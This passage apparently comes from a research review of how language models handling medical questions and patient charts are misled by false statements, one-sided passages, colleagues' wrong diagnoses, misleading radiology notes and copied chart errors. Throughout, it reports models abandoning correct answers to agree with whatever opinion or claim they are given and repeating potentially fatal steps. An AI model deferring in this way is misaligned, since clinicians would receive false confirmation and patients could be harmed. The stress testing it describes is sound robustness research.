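| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 75.6% | 47.5% | 39.9% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 83.1% | 32.6% | 61.7% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 83.5% | 29.9% | 65.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, minimal | 71.0% | 47.4% | 37.5% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, medium | 77.6% | 37.2% | 54.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6% | 30.6% | 59.4% | 31.7% |
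| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 41.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7% | 22.2% | 65.1% | 52.0% |
| Average | 71.1% | 38.0% | 51.5% | 18.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the strongest medical knowledge, but false statements made it lose almost as large a share of its correct answers as the weakest models. Stronger models had generally lost less in the tests with irrelevant sentences. A model with the relevant medical knowledge can easily ignore a joke, but a false hospital protocol contradicts that knowledge, so the model has to choose between them.

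More reasoning did not reliably help with that decision. It lowered the flip rates of GPT-5.4 and Claude by about three percentage points each but raised Flash-Lite's by more than 16. The smaller changes may be due to chance, since Zhou and colleagues tested Claude with ordinary prompts on the same 600 questions in two experiments and found flip rates of 35.0% and 39.0%.

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and Claude only on statements with a named source. With reasoning, GPT-5.4's flip rate fell from 54.1% to 47.1% for claims attributed to an authority but rose slightly, from 53.4% to 55.1%, for unattributed claims. Claude's results followed the same pattern. Perhaps a model can evaluate a named source but treats an unattributed claim as part of the case.

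The mixed test was much easier, with an average flip rate of 18.7%. Average accuracy barely changed, at 70.5%, because the models lost about 12 percentage points on questions they had first answered correctly and gained about 11 on questions they had first answered wrong. The leading commercial models kept more than 90% of their correct answers, so they could usually pick out the true statement when it was present. MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, lost more than half of its correct answers.

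### Sound items and doubtful ones

A changed answer is an error only if the original answer is still correct after the new statement is added. One published example adds the sentence "Recent high-osmolar contrast caused this patient's acute kidney injury." Contrast dyes used in X-ray imaging can damage the kidneys, and the reader cannot check the claim about this patient, so a physician who read it as part of the history might reasonably change the diagnosis.

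Fourteen clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers from seven countries checked a sample of 89 items. They judged that the original answer was still the best in 75 (84.3%), and that the added claim was clearly false in only 65 (73.0%). In the remaining items, a model may have been right to change its answer.

If the sample is representative and the models changed their answer on every item where the original was no longer clearly correct, those items would account for 15.7 points of the 51.5% flip rate, and the rate on the remaining items would be about 42%. Also excluding every item where the claim was not clearly false, which leaves 73.0% of items instead of 84.3%, would lower the rate to about 34%. Even in these worst cases, the average model would lose at least a third of its correct answers.

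Doubtful items matter more for the best model because they could make up a larger share of its errors. By the same two calculations, GPT-5.4's rate would fall from 36.1% to about 24% or 12%. We can be confident that false statements mislead it, but its true rate could be well below the published one.

The panel also rated the potential harm of 89 responses by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 34 of them (38.2%), the answer was wrong, relied on the false statement and could have caused serious harm. Of the 89 responses, 75 were wrong, a far higher share than in the main test, so the sample consisted mostly of cases where the model had been misled. The 38.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often the three models give dangerous answers in general.

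The panel rated 34 of the 75 wrong answers (45%) as seriously harmful, which is more informative than the share of all 89 responses. Wind and colleagues' radiologist classed a similar share of errors, 40% to 47%, as high-risk, although he used a different definition. The panel's responses counted as seriously harmful if either of two reviewers thought so. When Zhou and colleagues required both to agree, the share of all 89 responses fell from 38.2% to 20.2%.

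### One-sided evidence after the first answer

A clinician may respond to a chart assistant's answer by pasting in text that seems to contradict it. Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, tested this with 1,273 MedQA questions and five models from 2025. Each model first answered the plain question, then received one of several follow-up messages and answered again.

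| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After "double-check" | After a senior clinician's wrong suggestion | After a one-sided passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2 | 81.5 | 54.0 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 32.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 27.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2 | 64.4 | 32.9 | 24.4 |

GPT-4.1 wrote the passages in the last column, usually four to ten sentences in favour of the second most likely option. The follow-up message presented the passage as relevant information the user had found, with a request that the model reconsider. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so it must often have adopted the option the passage favoured.

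Manczak and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to keep these passages medically accurate and not to contradict the correct answer. Such a passage resembles a longer version of a weak clue, because it contains true information about one disease and none about the others. A literature search can unintentionally produce the same imbalance, as it did for the child with ehrlichiosis, when the program searched only for evidence about parvovirus.

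Manczak and colleagues conclude that models resist misleading text in the first prompt but not later in a conversation. Their main comparison cannot separate timing from content, because the first-prompt tests used short suggestions or reworded answer options, while the long passages appeared only in follow-ups. They did test suggestions of a wrong answer at both points. GPT-4.1 averaged 92.1% in the first prompt and 89.5% afterwards, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 89.3% and 48.6%. Timing may therefore matter a lot for some models, though the wording of the suggestions also differed. MedMisBench shows that a false sentence in the first prompt can also seriously mislead models.

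Asking a model to reconsider may itself imply that its first answer was wrong. One message told the models only to identify and remove assumptions that went beyond the question. GPT-4.1's score then fell by less than a point, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 91.2% to 69.6%, even though the message contained no new medical information. The researchers used Claude without its reasoning mode, and Anthropic has since released much stronger models.

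### What these rates mean for an ordinary chart

Zhou and colleagues drew MedMisBench from collections holding 25,726 questions and kept fewer than half. Among other exclusions, they dropped questions where a false claim could not be made to fit every wrong option. They then had a model write each false sentence to support one particular wrong answer. The 51.5% flip rate therefore should not be read as the chance that an error in a chart will make an answer wrong.

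Most errors in a real chart were not written to mislead, and many are irrelevant to the question being asked. A wrong date for a knee operation, for example, will not affect the answer to a question about antibiotics. The risk depends on how often the prompt contains a relevant false statement and on how the model responds to it. Suppose that 5% of prompts contained one (an invented figure) and that GPT-5.4 responded as it did in the exam test. It would lose about 1.8% of its correct answers if nothing in the prompt contradicted the false statement, and about 0.2% if the prompt also contained a true statement supporting the right answer.

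In another respect, the exam questions are easier than a chart. Most of the false sentences concern general medicine, such as when to give metoprolol, and a model can reject them using what it learned in training. A model cannot use its training to detect a false entry about a particular patient, such as the "history of pulmonary embolism" that a scan had disproved. If the scan report is missing from the prompt, the flip rate for that entry might approach 100%, even for a model that usually rejects false statements. Tests with inserted sentences cannot show how often naturally occurring chart errors have this effect.

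The Mount Sinai discharge notes are closer to real records, but physicians deliberately inserted the errors there too. Neither study had physicians answer the same prompts, so we don't know how many physicians late in a shift would have noticed the hot-water laxative or disregarded a protocol that seemed to come from their own hospital.

### Following the evidence or challenging it

Retrieval is useful because a model follows what it retrieves. If a guideline changed last month, a good tool should use the new version even though it contradicts the training data. However, a model that accepts every document will repeat any errors they contain. If it instead rejected every surprising document, it would avoid false protocols but also miss new ones.

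Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested when models stop following the evidence they are given. They took 203 questions about clinical trial results, each with the trial reports needed to answer it, and replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word such as "blirbex", an unrelated real treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as heroin or mustard gas. Nine models then had to decide whether the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or answer "uncertain".

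Without the trial reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the substitutes than for the original treatments. With the reports, this difference nearly vanished, and the models mostly gave the answer that was correct for the original drug. They did this about as often for mustard gas as for a made-up word. A further instruction to be sceptical produced more "uncertain" answers, but the average difference between the substitutes and the original treatments was still under 13 percentage points for every model.

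In its reasoning, one model wrote that a "SIM card" in a trial might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. Another wrote that cocaine would never form part of an HIV treatment and questioned the article, but such objections were rare once the trial reports were in the prompt. Mo and colleagues also examined how one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, represented the word "toaster" internally. The representation was at first distinct from those of the treatments, but after about six mentions in the altered trials it was indistinguishable from that of a treatment.

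These results are less alarming than they sound, because the questions began with a phrase like "given these studies". If the studies report fewer deaths with heroin, "lower" describes them accurately. A made-up word is also a poor test of credulity, since new drugs have names that mean nothing to a model trained before their approval, and a model should believe a well-conducted trial of "blirbex". Mo and colleagues say that they are not prescribing how models should respond to every such case.

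The models' response to the bowling ball trial report is harder to excuse. A researcher who received such a report would probably summarise it if asked, but would add that something had gone wrong with the document. The models could have done the same, especially in free-text answers, but they seldom did. An answer can give a source's conclusion and also say why it looks wrong. Tests that count only the chosen option give no credit for such a warning, although it could help the clinician catch the error.

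A general warning makes models more cautious but doesn't identify which statement to distrust. Zhou and colleagues tested one on 600 questions, warning the models that the added context might be false, outdated or irrelevant. The flip rate fell from 62.3% to 48.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 39.0% to 28.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini's accuracy on the unaltered questions also fell, from 85.3% to 81.5%. That drop may be partly chance, but one would expect a drop if the warning also made the model doubt true information. Mo and colleagues used a separate program to point out the implausible evidence to two small models, but the models still tended to follow it.

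Letting a strong model check the claim against another source worked better. Zhou and colleagues gave two Gemini models a web search tool for 93 very hard questions. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 27 correctly, but got 22 of those wrong when the prompt included a false statement. With search, it answered 31 correctly and got five of those wrong after the false statement. Flash-Lite, the weaker model, still lost 11 of its 27 correct answers with search. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a capable model does better when it can look a claim up than when it must choose between the prompt and its memory. A web search can show that a guideline is false, but it can't verify an entry in a patient's history.

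## Earlier opinions: chief complaints, colleagues' diagnoses and prior reports

Much of a patient's history consists of opinions, such as a nurse's note on why the patient came, a colleague's suspected diagnosis or a radiologist's reading of last year's X-ray. Most of these opinions are sound, and a tool will often do better if it reads them. But an opinion can outweigh later findings merely because it came first or because a colleague gave it. This kind of anchoring is harder to show than distraction in general, because an experimenter has to change the order or source of the information while keeping the facts the same.

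### The chief complaint at triage

A triage nurse records the patient's chief complaint (the main reason for coming), checks vital signs, takes a short history and decides how urgent the case is. Most US emergency departments rate urgency with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, asked six models for this rating at five points in each conversation. The first point came after four turns, which cover the chief complaint. At each later point, the models saw another quarter of the conversation that followed those four turns. Language models wrote 425 of the conversations from real emergency records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50.

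The table shows agreement with the correct level in the 425 conversations, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. A kappa of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. The first column shows agreement for the finished record behind each conversation. The last two columns show the score for the whole conversation, adjusted by the reported changes.

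| Model | Finished record | Opening four turns | Whole conversation | Whole, without the opening | Whole, opening moved to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
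| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

No model scored clearly higher at the end of the conversation than after the first four turns, and the two Qwen models scored clearly lower. Scores were higher on the 50 conversations that clinicians wrote (0.48 to 0.63 at the end), but they did not clearly improve from the first measurement to the last either.

To separate the effect of the complaint's content from that of its position, Srirag and colleagues first deleted the opening. At the first point, the models had to judge from other turns, and their agreement with the correct level fell by 0.03 to 0.21, so the complaint was informative. They then moved the opening to the end of the conversation. Once the models had read everything, their scores differed from the originals by no more than chance would explain.

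Srirag and colleagues call the result anchoring on the chief complaint, but the term fits only loosely. A model that held to whatever it read first should have done worse when the complaint came last, and the models did not. Shuffling all the turns made no clear difference to the final scores either. Physicians in the Rotterdam experiment did much worse when a distracting detail came early in a complex case than when it came late. The triage note that named heart failure may also have influenced physicians partly because they read it first, but these results give little reason to think order affects the models in the same way.

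Deleting the complaint lowered the final score by only 0.01 to 0.09, and the loss was clear for just three models. The later turns evidently contain much of the same information, since models that saw only those turns could guess the complaint fairly well. The models seem to base their ratings on the general nature of the problem, which they can infer from either part, and to make little use of the details that should raise or lower the urgency. Their answers cluster at levels 2 and 3, and all six models rated many of the most urgent patients too low.

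The models could find the details when asked. In the later turns of the 425 conversations, Claude and GPT-5.5 each identified an average of 3.8 warning signs per patient at level 1 and 1.8 at level 5. But in the four open models, whose probabilities the researchers could read directly, the probability of the correct level fell during the conversation to between about a half and a sixth of its starting value. The scores fell much less, so the models had probably become surer of the same wrong levels.

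Three clinicians with emergency experience read 50 of the model-written conversations and could wait as long as they liked before choosing a level. Their agreement with the correct level was 0.89 to 0.94, while the best model, given the same choice, reached 0.30. The clinicians generally waited longer. The sample is small and the clinicians are co-authors of the paper, but their scores show that the conversations contained enough information to get the level right. The models had their reasoning modes off in the main test, and switching these on lowered the final scores of all six.

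### A model's own first diagnosis

The early opinion may also be the model's own diagnosis. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of blood cancer and related diseases. The models had to request each piece of information separately and give a diagnosis at three stages, from the first outpatient visit to the final molecular results.

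One patient was a 70-year-old man with a new lump on his ankle. Claude Sonnet 4.6's initial list of seven possible diagnoses put Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV, first and lymphoma sixth. The man was taking co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, which prevent infections in people with weakened immune systems and which the model treated as a sign of HIV. He did not have HIV. He was taking the drugs because he had had a transplant for lymphoma, which had now come back.

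Nothing in this chart was false, so checking its entries for accuracy would not have prevented the error, but asking why the man took the drugs might have. A second language model graded the reasoning and labelled the error anchoring, and the researchers reviewed the excerpt. The error looks at least as much like confirmation bias, because Kaposi's sarcoma was at the top of the list before the drugs seemed to support it.

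Of 323 first-stage diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 34% were fully correct by the last stage. Braitsch and colleagues interpret this as pronounced anchoring, but the standard for a correct answer also rose from stage to stage. In one case, myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, was a sufficient diagnosis at first, but the final answer had to name the leukaemia it had turned into, along with its genetic subtype and risk group. Models that identified the leukaemia but left out part of the classification were scored as having got worse, although they had revised their diagnosis to fit the new evidence.

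A clearer finding is that the models requested less of the available information at the last stage, 26% compared with about 57% at each of the first two. A result that a model never requests cannot correct its first impression. Correction rates varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its faulty first diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

### A colleague's diagnosis

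Doctors may tell a chart assistant what they suspect before asking for its view. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the effect using 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 variants of eight models. Most of the variants differed in how long the model reasons. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list and an instruction to do its own analysis. The list was either an expert version, which included the correct diagnosis, or a misguided version, which left it out and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might take.

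With the expert list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and every variant improved. With the misguided list, they included it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate at its high reasoning setting did not fall.

Hiding colleagues' opinions from the model would therefore do more harm than good in most settings. On these averages, sharing the clinician's list helps overall if the list contains the correct diagnosis more than about 21% of the time (5.4 / (5.4 + 20.4)).

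That threshold is too favourable to sharing, for two reasons. A model could gain the 20 points by copying the answer from the expert's list, and Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning. A clinician who already has the correct diagnosis also has less need for a tool that repeats it. A second opinion is most useful when the clinician has missed the diagnosis, which is when including the clinician's view made the models worse. For models that are easily swayed, Lopez and colleagues suggest getting the model's list before entering one's own. This gives the clinician an independent opinion, and they can still share information afterwards.

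In a further test, the researchers challenged each model's chosen diagnosis, arguing for the correct one when the model was wrong and for a plausible alternative when it was right.

| Model | Wrong at first, switched to the correct diagnosis | Right at first, switched to the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
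| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o agreed with nearly every opinion it was given, so its agreement gave the clinician almost no information. GPT-5 with reasoning was hard to mislead, but it also kept nearly three-quarters of its wrong diagnoses after being given the case for the right one. Reasoning made it less likely to change its diagnosis in response to either right or wrong opinions, so a test that used only wrong opinions would have shown only the improvement.

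The effect of the clinician giving reasons also varied by model. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the clinician cited findings to support an alternative, and in 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, giving up a correct diagnosis in 42.9% of cases after an argument and 73.9% after a bare assertion. Charts contain many bare assertions, because problem lists name diseases without giving the reasons for the diagnoses.

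Lopez and colleagues also tried adding a statement of doubt, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", to the clinician's message. They tested this and two related prompts on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The misguided list alone lowered GPT-5's inclusion of the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and adding the statement eliminated this drop. Claude's rate fell from 70.5% to 67.3% with the list alone and rose to 73.0% with the statement. All three models kept the benefit of the expert list.

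The last result makes the method practical. Clinicians who are wrong usually don't know it, so a warning that worked only when they felt unsure would miss many errors. Here the same warning accompanied both good and bad opinions, and the models still used the good ones. The warning mostly helped the models include the correct diagnosis on their lists. For GPT-5 and Gemini, it did little to return that diagnosis to first place.

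Clinicians had rated steps in the misguided lists by how much harm they could do. Across the three models and three prompts, the share of moderately harmful steps that a model repeated in more than half of its 20 runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. For steps that could cause death, it fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs without any of the prompts, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with them. The risk per answer is lower than these figures because a patient's doctor normally sees only one run, but the prompts did not reliably reduce that risk for potentially fatal steps.

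### Earlier reports and X-rays

A radiologist's report that was correct about an earlier X-ray can be wrong about today's. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested how ten models that read both images and text handle this, using 240 chest X-rays. Each model had to choose the main finding from 12 options, first from the X-ray alone and then from the same X-ray with either text or an earlier X-ray added. The added material was either reliable or misleading. For the misleading texts, a radiologist rewrote the originals to point to a plausible finding that the current X-ray did not show. The misleading earlier X-ray came from another patient who had that finding.

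The models averaged 23.7% correct from the X-ray alone. The table gives averages for the ten models, with accuracy calculated from their individual scores.

| Added to the X-ray | Correct, reliable version | Correct, misleading version | Flip rate, reliable | Flip rate, misleading | Share of misleading flips to the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the examination | 29.9% | 18.2% | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
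| Report on the earlier X-ray | 33.2% | 13.3% | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Draft note on the current X-ray | 66.2% | 9.3% | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| The earlier X-ray itself | 22.8% | 19.4% | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |

Here too, ignoring earlier opinions would have a cost. The genuine earlier report raised average accuracy by more than nine points, and the rewritten one lowered it by about ten. (The reliable draft note raised it much more, but that note came from the current report and so gave the answer away.)

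The flip rates for misleading content are less alarming when compared with those for genuine content. A misleading earlier report changed 61% of correct answers, but a genuine one changed 28%. Some of the changes after a genuine report may have been reasonable, because it describes an earlier day and need not match the current finding. But an arrow pointing at the actual abnormality also changed 42% of correct answers, which suggests that many of them were unstable. The wrong patient's X-ray changed 36% of correct answers, only slightly more than the right patient's, so most of those changes probably reflect the same instability.

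Some of the correct answers were surely luck. Guessing among 12 options would be right about 8% of the time, and Llama 3.2 scored 8.3% from the X-ray alone. Its flip rates are based on the 20 X-rays it first read correctly, and even the best model's are based on only 86. There is stronger evidence that misleading text steers models toward the finding it suggests than there is for any single flip rate. Nearly three-quarters of the flips after misleading text were to the suggested finding, compared with 18% after misleading images, and the difference was about as large among the models that read X-rays better.

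Lee and colleagues describe this as over-reliance on text. But if a model reads one X-ray in four correctly and radiologists' notes are usually right, it would be reasonable for the model to rely on the note rather than its own reading of the image. Its answer then adds nothing to the note, however, and a doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will be more confident than the evidence allows.

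Radiology exam questions show a similar contrast between text and images. According to *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto gave ten models 200 text questions and 200 questions with an image. They then added three kinds of misleading prompt.

| Added to the question | Correct, text only | Correct, with image |
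|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| A striking but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| A hint that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| A confident, expert-sounding statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |

The expert-sounding statement reduced the models' correct answers by about a quarter on the text questions and about three-quarters on the image questions. The models were again easiest to sway on the material they read least well. Every score in the lower part of the image column is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models must often have followed the prompt to a wrong answer.

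Dietrich suspects that training leads models to treat authoritative wording as a sign of correctness. The comparison can't establish this, because the three prompts differed in content as well as tone. Zhou and colleagues randomly varied the source of false claims and found that naming an authority made little difference on average.

### A relative's reassurance

People without medical training also offer opinions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), by Ramaswamy and colleagues, tested a consumer product that advises people how urgently to seek care. *Nature Medicine* published the results on February 23, 2026, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The researchers wrote 60 messages about 30 medical situations and sent each in 16 versions. Half of the versions included a remark, described in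 eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, in which a relative or friend played down the symptoms.

In borderline cases, where physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, the advice shifted in 8 of 240 answers without the remark and 32 of 240 with it. The shift was mostly towards less urgent care. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but only about three of the 480 answers fell below the range physicians accepted, so the remark changed the advice mainly where either choice was defensible. In clear cases that needed prompt or emergency care, the product underrated the urgency in 20 of 112 answers without the remark and 15 of 112 with it, so there was no sign of harm.

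The 51.6% rate of underrated emergencies that Jia, Omar and colleagues cited also comes from this test. It covers 64 answers about two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Of the 33 errors, 28 concerned the asthma patient. The product recognised stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta in all 128 answers about them.

The required format also affects such results. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic versions of the 60 messages to six other models. On the four messages behind the 51.6% figure, these models underrated the urgency in 17% of answers when they had to reply with a single letter, as in the original format, and in 50% when they replied in their own words to a more natural version of the message. All the free-text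 errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scorers had to count as "within 24–48 hours" because the scale had no closer option. A shift between neighbouring levels, like the one the relative's remark caused, could be just as sensitive to the format.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested two models on all 16 versions of one asthma message and one ketoacidosis message. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus did so in 16 of 32 answers, and its advice varied most when the message included the reassuring remark. For some models, then, the effect may extend to real emergencies.

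## Searching a patient's own chart, including notes written by AI

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote or selected the misleading text. Real charts contain accidental errors, which clinicians spread by copying older text into new notes, a practice called copy-forward.

The largest count of copied text comes from Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes about nearly two million patients. The study counted a word as duplicate if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Duplicates made up 50.1% of the text. In common types of note, the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, and it approached 60% in the largest records. Nearly half of the duplicate text came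 from a note by a different author, although some of those matches may reflect shared templates. The method misses paraphrases, so the records probably contain more repetition than it found.

Steinkamp and colleagues see copying as a sensible response to record systems that start a new document for every visit. Few other clinicians will have time to find a fact left in last year's note. Most copied statements are presumably still true, but copying also produces what they call "viral copies of errata", errors copied so many times that nobody can correct them all.

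Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, looked for errors in copied text in the notes of an intensive care unit in Oregon. Copied text made up 42% of residents' notes in 2017 and 56% in 2022, while the share that residents typed or dictated halved to 9%. A reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 notes with the orders, test results and medication records of the previous 24 hours and found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes.

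Of these errors, 320 were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. The other 201, a little over one per note, were wrong or outdated statements. One note reported that a blood measurement had improved and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, but the measurement had since worsened and the team had restarted the drug.

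Notes with more copied text had more outdated statements, but the correlation was weak (0.22). The reviewer checked only copied text, so the study cannot show whether residents make fewer errors when they type. Most copying errors seem to do no lasting damage. *Preventing copy and paste errors in EHRs*, a safety notice from the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, cites a study in which copy and paste caused 2.6% of the missed diagnoses that led patients to seek further unplanned care.

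A misread abbreviation can stay in a patient's chart for years. *Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012) describes a 78-year-old man who came to an emergency department with chest pain. His medical history and problem list included "PE", so the physician suspected another pulmonary embolism and ordered a CT scan. The man said he had never had a pulmonary embolism. Going back through the record, the physician found that "PE" had first appeared nearly ten years earlier, when it clearly stood for "physical examination". Someone had probably pasted it under "past medical history", and others had carried it forward since.

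The physician added one correction, but by then the record contained many copied mentions of the embolism. Hirschtick worries that a later doctor will copy from an older note and start the cycle again. PSNet's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* discusses a similar case, in which a man's notes repeated his wife's gynaecological history.

A statement can also become more certain when someone first writes it down. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one material way. The most common difference was missing facts, some of which a concise note can reasonably omit. But other notes turned a tentative remark into a firm one. For example, one note recorded "i think you've got a little contusion"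 as a definite diagnosis.

### Finding facts in long charts

Stanford's BRIE (Benchmark for Retrieving Information in EHRs), from September 2026, measures how well models answer questions from charts like these. The model that merged a patient's separate admissions and missed the culture report was being tested on BRIE.

Cahoon and colleagues started from the admission note for each of the 68 patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the 63,878 earlier notes into short dated facts and removed the repeats. It then wrote questions that the admitting doctor might have asked, with answers based only on those facts. Fifteen physicians reviewed 675 questions, with two physicians reviewing each one, and the researchers kept 508. A typical answer contains five facts.

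Nine models answered the questions, and the researchers varied how each model received the notes. They loaded the newest notes until the prompt was full or reached 180,000 tokens, or retrieved 50 passages by keyword or by meaning. Two Claude models also worked as agents, searching and reading in several steps. In total, the researchers tested 38 combinations of model and method.

The main measure was recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that also appeared in the model's reply. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest recall, 78%, when its prompt was filled with recent notes. With the same method, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 73% and GPT-5.4 reached 72%. The lowest recall for any combination of model and method was 28%. The replies also contained many facts that were not in the reference answers, so the researchers checked whether the models had made them up. In a sample of 50 questions, the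 chart supported 99.2% of the facts in the replies.

The models left out far more than they invented. A doctor who knows the patient may notice an invented operation, but a reply that leaves out a hospital admission reads just like a complete one.

Omissions can mislead in the same way as false entries. When asked about earlier pancreatitis in a patient who had come in with upper abdominal pain, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported two episodes linked to alcohol, in December 2020 and May 2022. It left out admissions in June and August 2022, when the patient's lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. The two reported episodes were real, but a doctor who read only about them could easily take the new pain for a third episode.

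Some of the missing facts were arguably not needed. For 100 of the questions, the researchers wrote alternative answers based on different readings of the question, and physicians accepted at least one alternative for 87 of them. When each reply was scored against whichever answer it matched best, average recall rose by 12 points. Taking the best of several scores nearly always raises the result, so this probably exaggerates how much of the shortfall was due to disagreement. Recall also gives every fact equal weight, so omitting a transplant lowers the score no more than omitting a date.

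The way a model received its notes affected which facts it missed. The table shows average losses in recall, in percentage points. The middle column compares questions that need evidence from several encounters with questions that a single source can answer.

| How the model received the notes | Loss when the answer combined several encounters | Loss when some evidence lay over 180,000 tokens back |
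|---|---|---|
| Newest notes, until the prompt was full | 12 | 16 |
| Newest notes, up to 180,000 tokens | 10 | 25 |
| Keyword search | 14 | No clear loss |
| Search by meaning | 13 | No clear loss |
| Agent searching in several steps | 20 | No clear loss |

Search by meaning worked as well as or better than filling the prompt with recent notes, and the models read 69% less text. It helped the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the most, raising its recall from 43% to about 61%. One patient with a bone marrow disease had had a biopsy showing normal marrow function, which made a relapse less likely. Claude Opus 4.7 found the biopsy report when it used search by meaning, but contradicted itself about whether the biopsy existed when given the recent notes instead.

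The agents did worst on questions about several encounters, although searching in several steps might seem better suited to them. Overall, the two Claude models' recall was 8 and 4 points lower as agents than with recent notes loaded. These agents could search only by keyword, and Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after about four steps on average, so a better-equipped agent might do well.

Cahoon and colleagues attribute the misses with recent notes partly to duplicated text. If they are right, deleting the duplicates should help. A Stanford team with some of the same members tested this with TRACE, a program that removes template text and keeps only the first copy of each copied passage (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*). In one earlier study they cite, only 18% of the text in 23,630 hospital progress notes was written by the notes' authors,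 and the rest was copied or came from templates.

TRACE shortened the charts of 1,000 patients by 47.3% by removing duplicates. Models then extracted facts from the shortened notes about as well as from the originals. Their average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when models miss facts or report wrong ones, changed by less than 0.01 in each group of patients. Duplicates therefore made these tasks more expensive without making them noticeably harder. The tasks were fairly simple, though, such as listing a liver-transplant patient's other diseases. Duplicates may do more harm when a model has to work out which of several similar events came last.

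Removing duplicates does not remove errors. In the chart of the man with chest pain, TRACE would probably have kept one copy of the false history, dated years ago instead of last month. A model might give a single old entry less weight, but the TRACE experiments did not test that.

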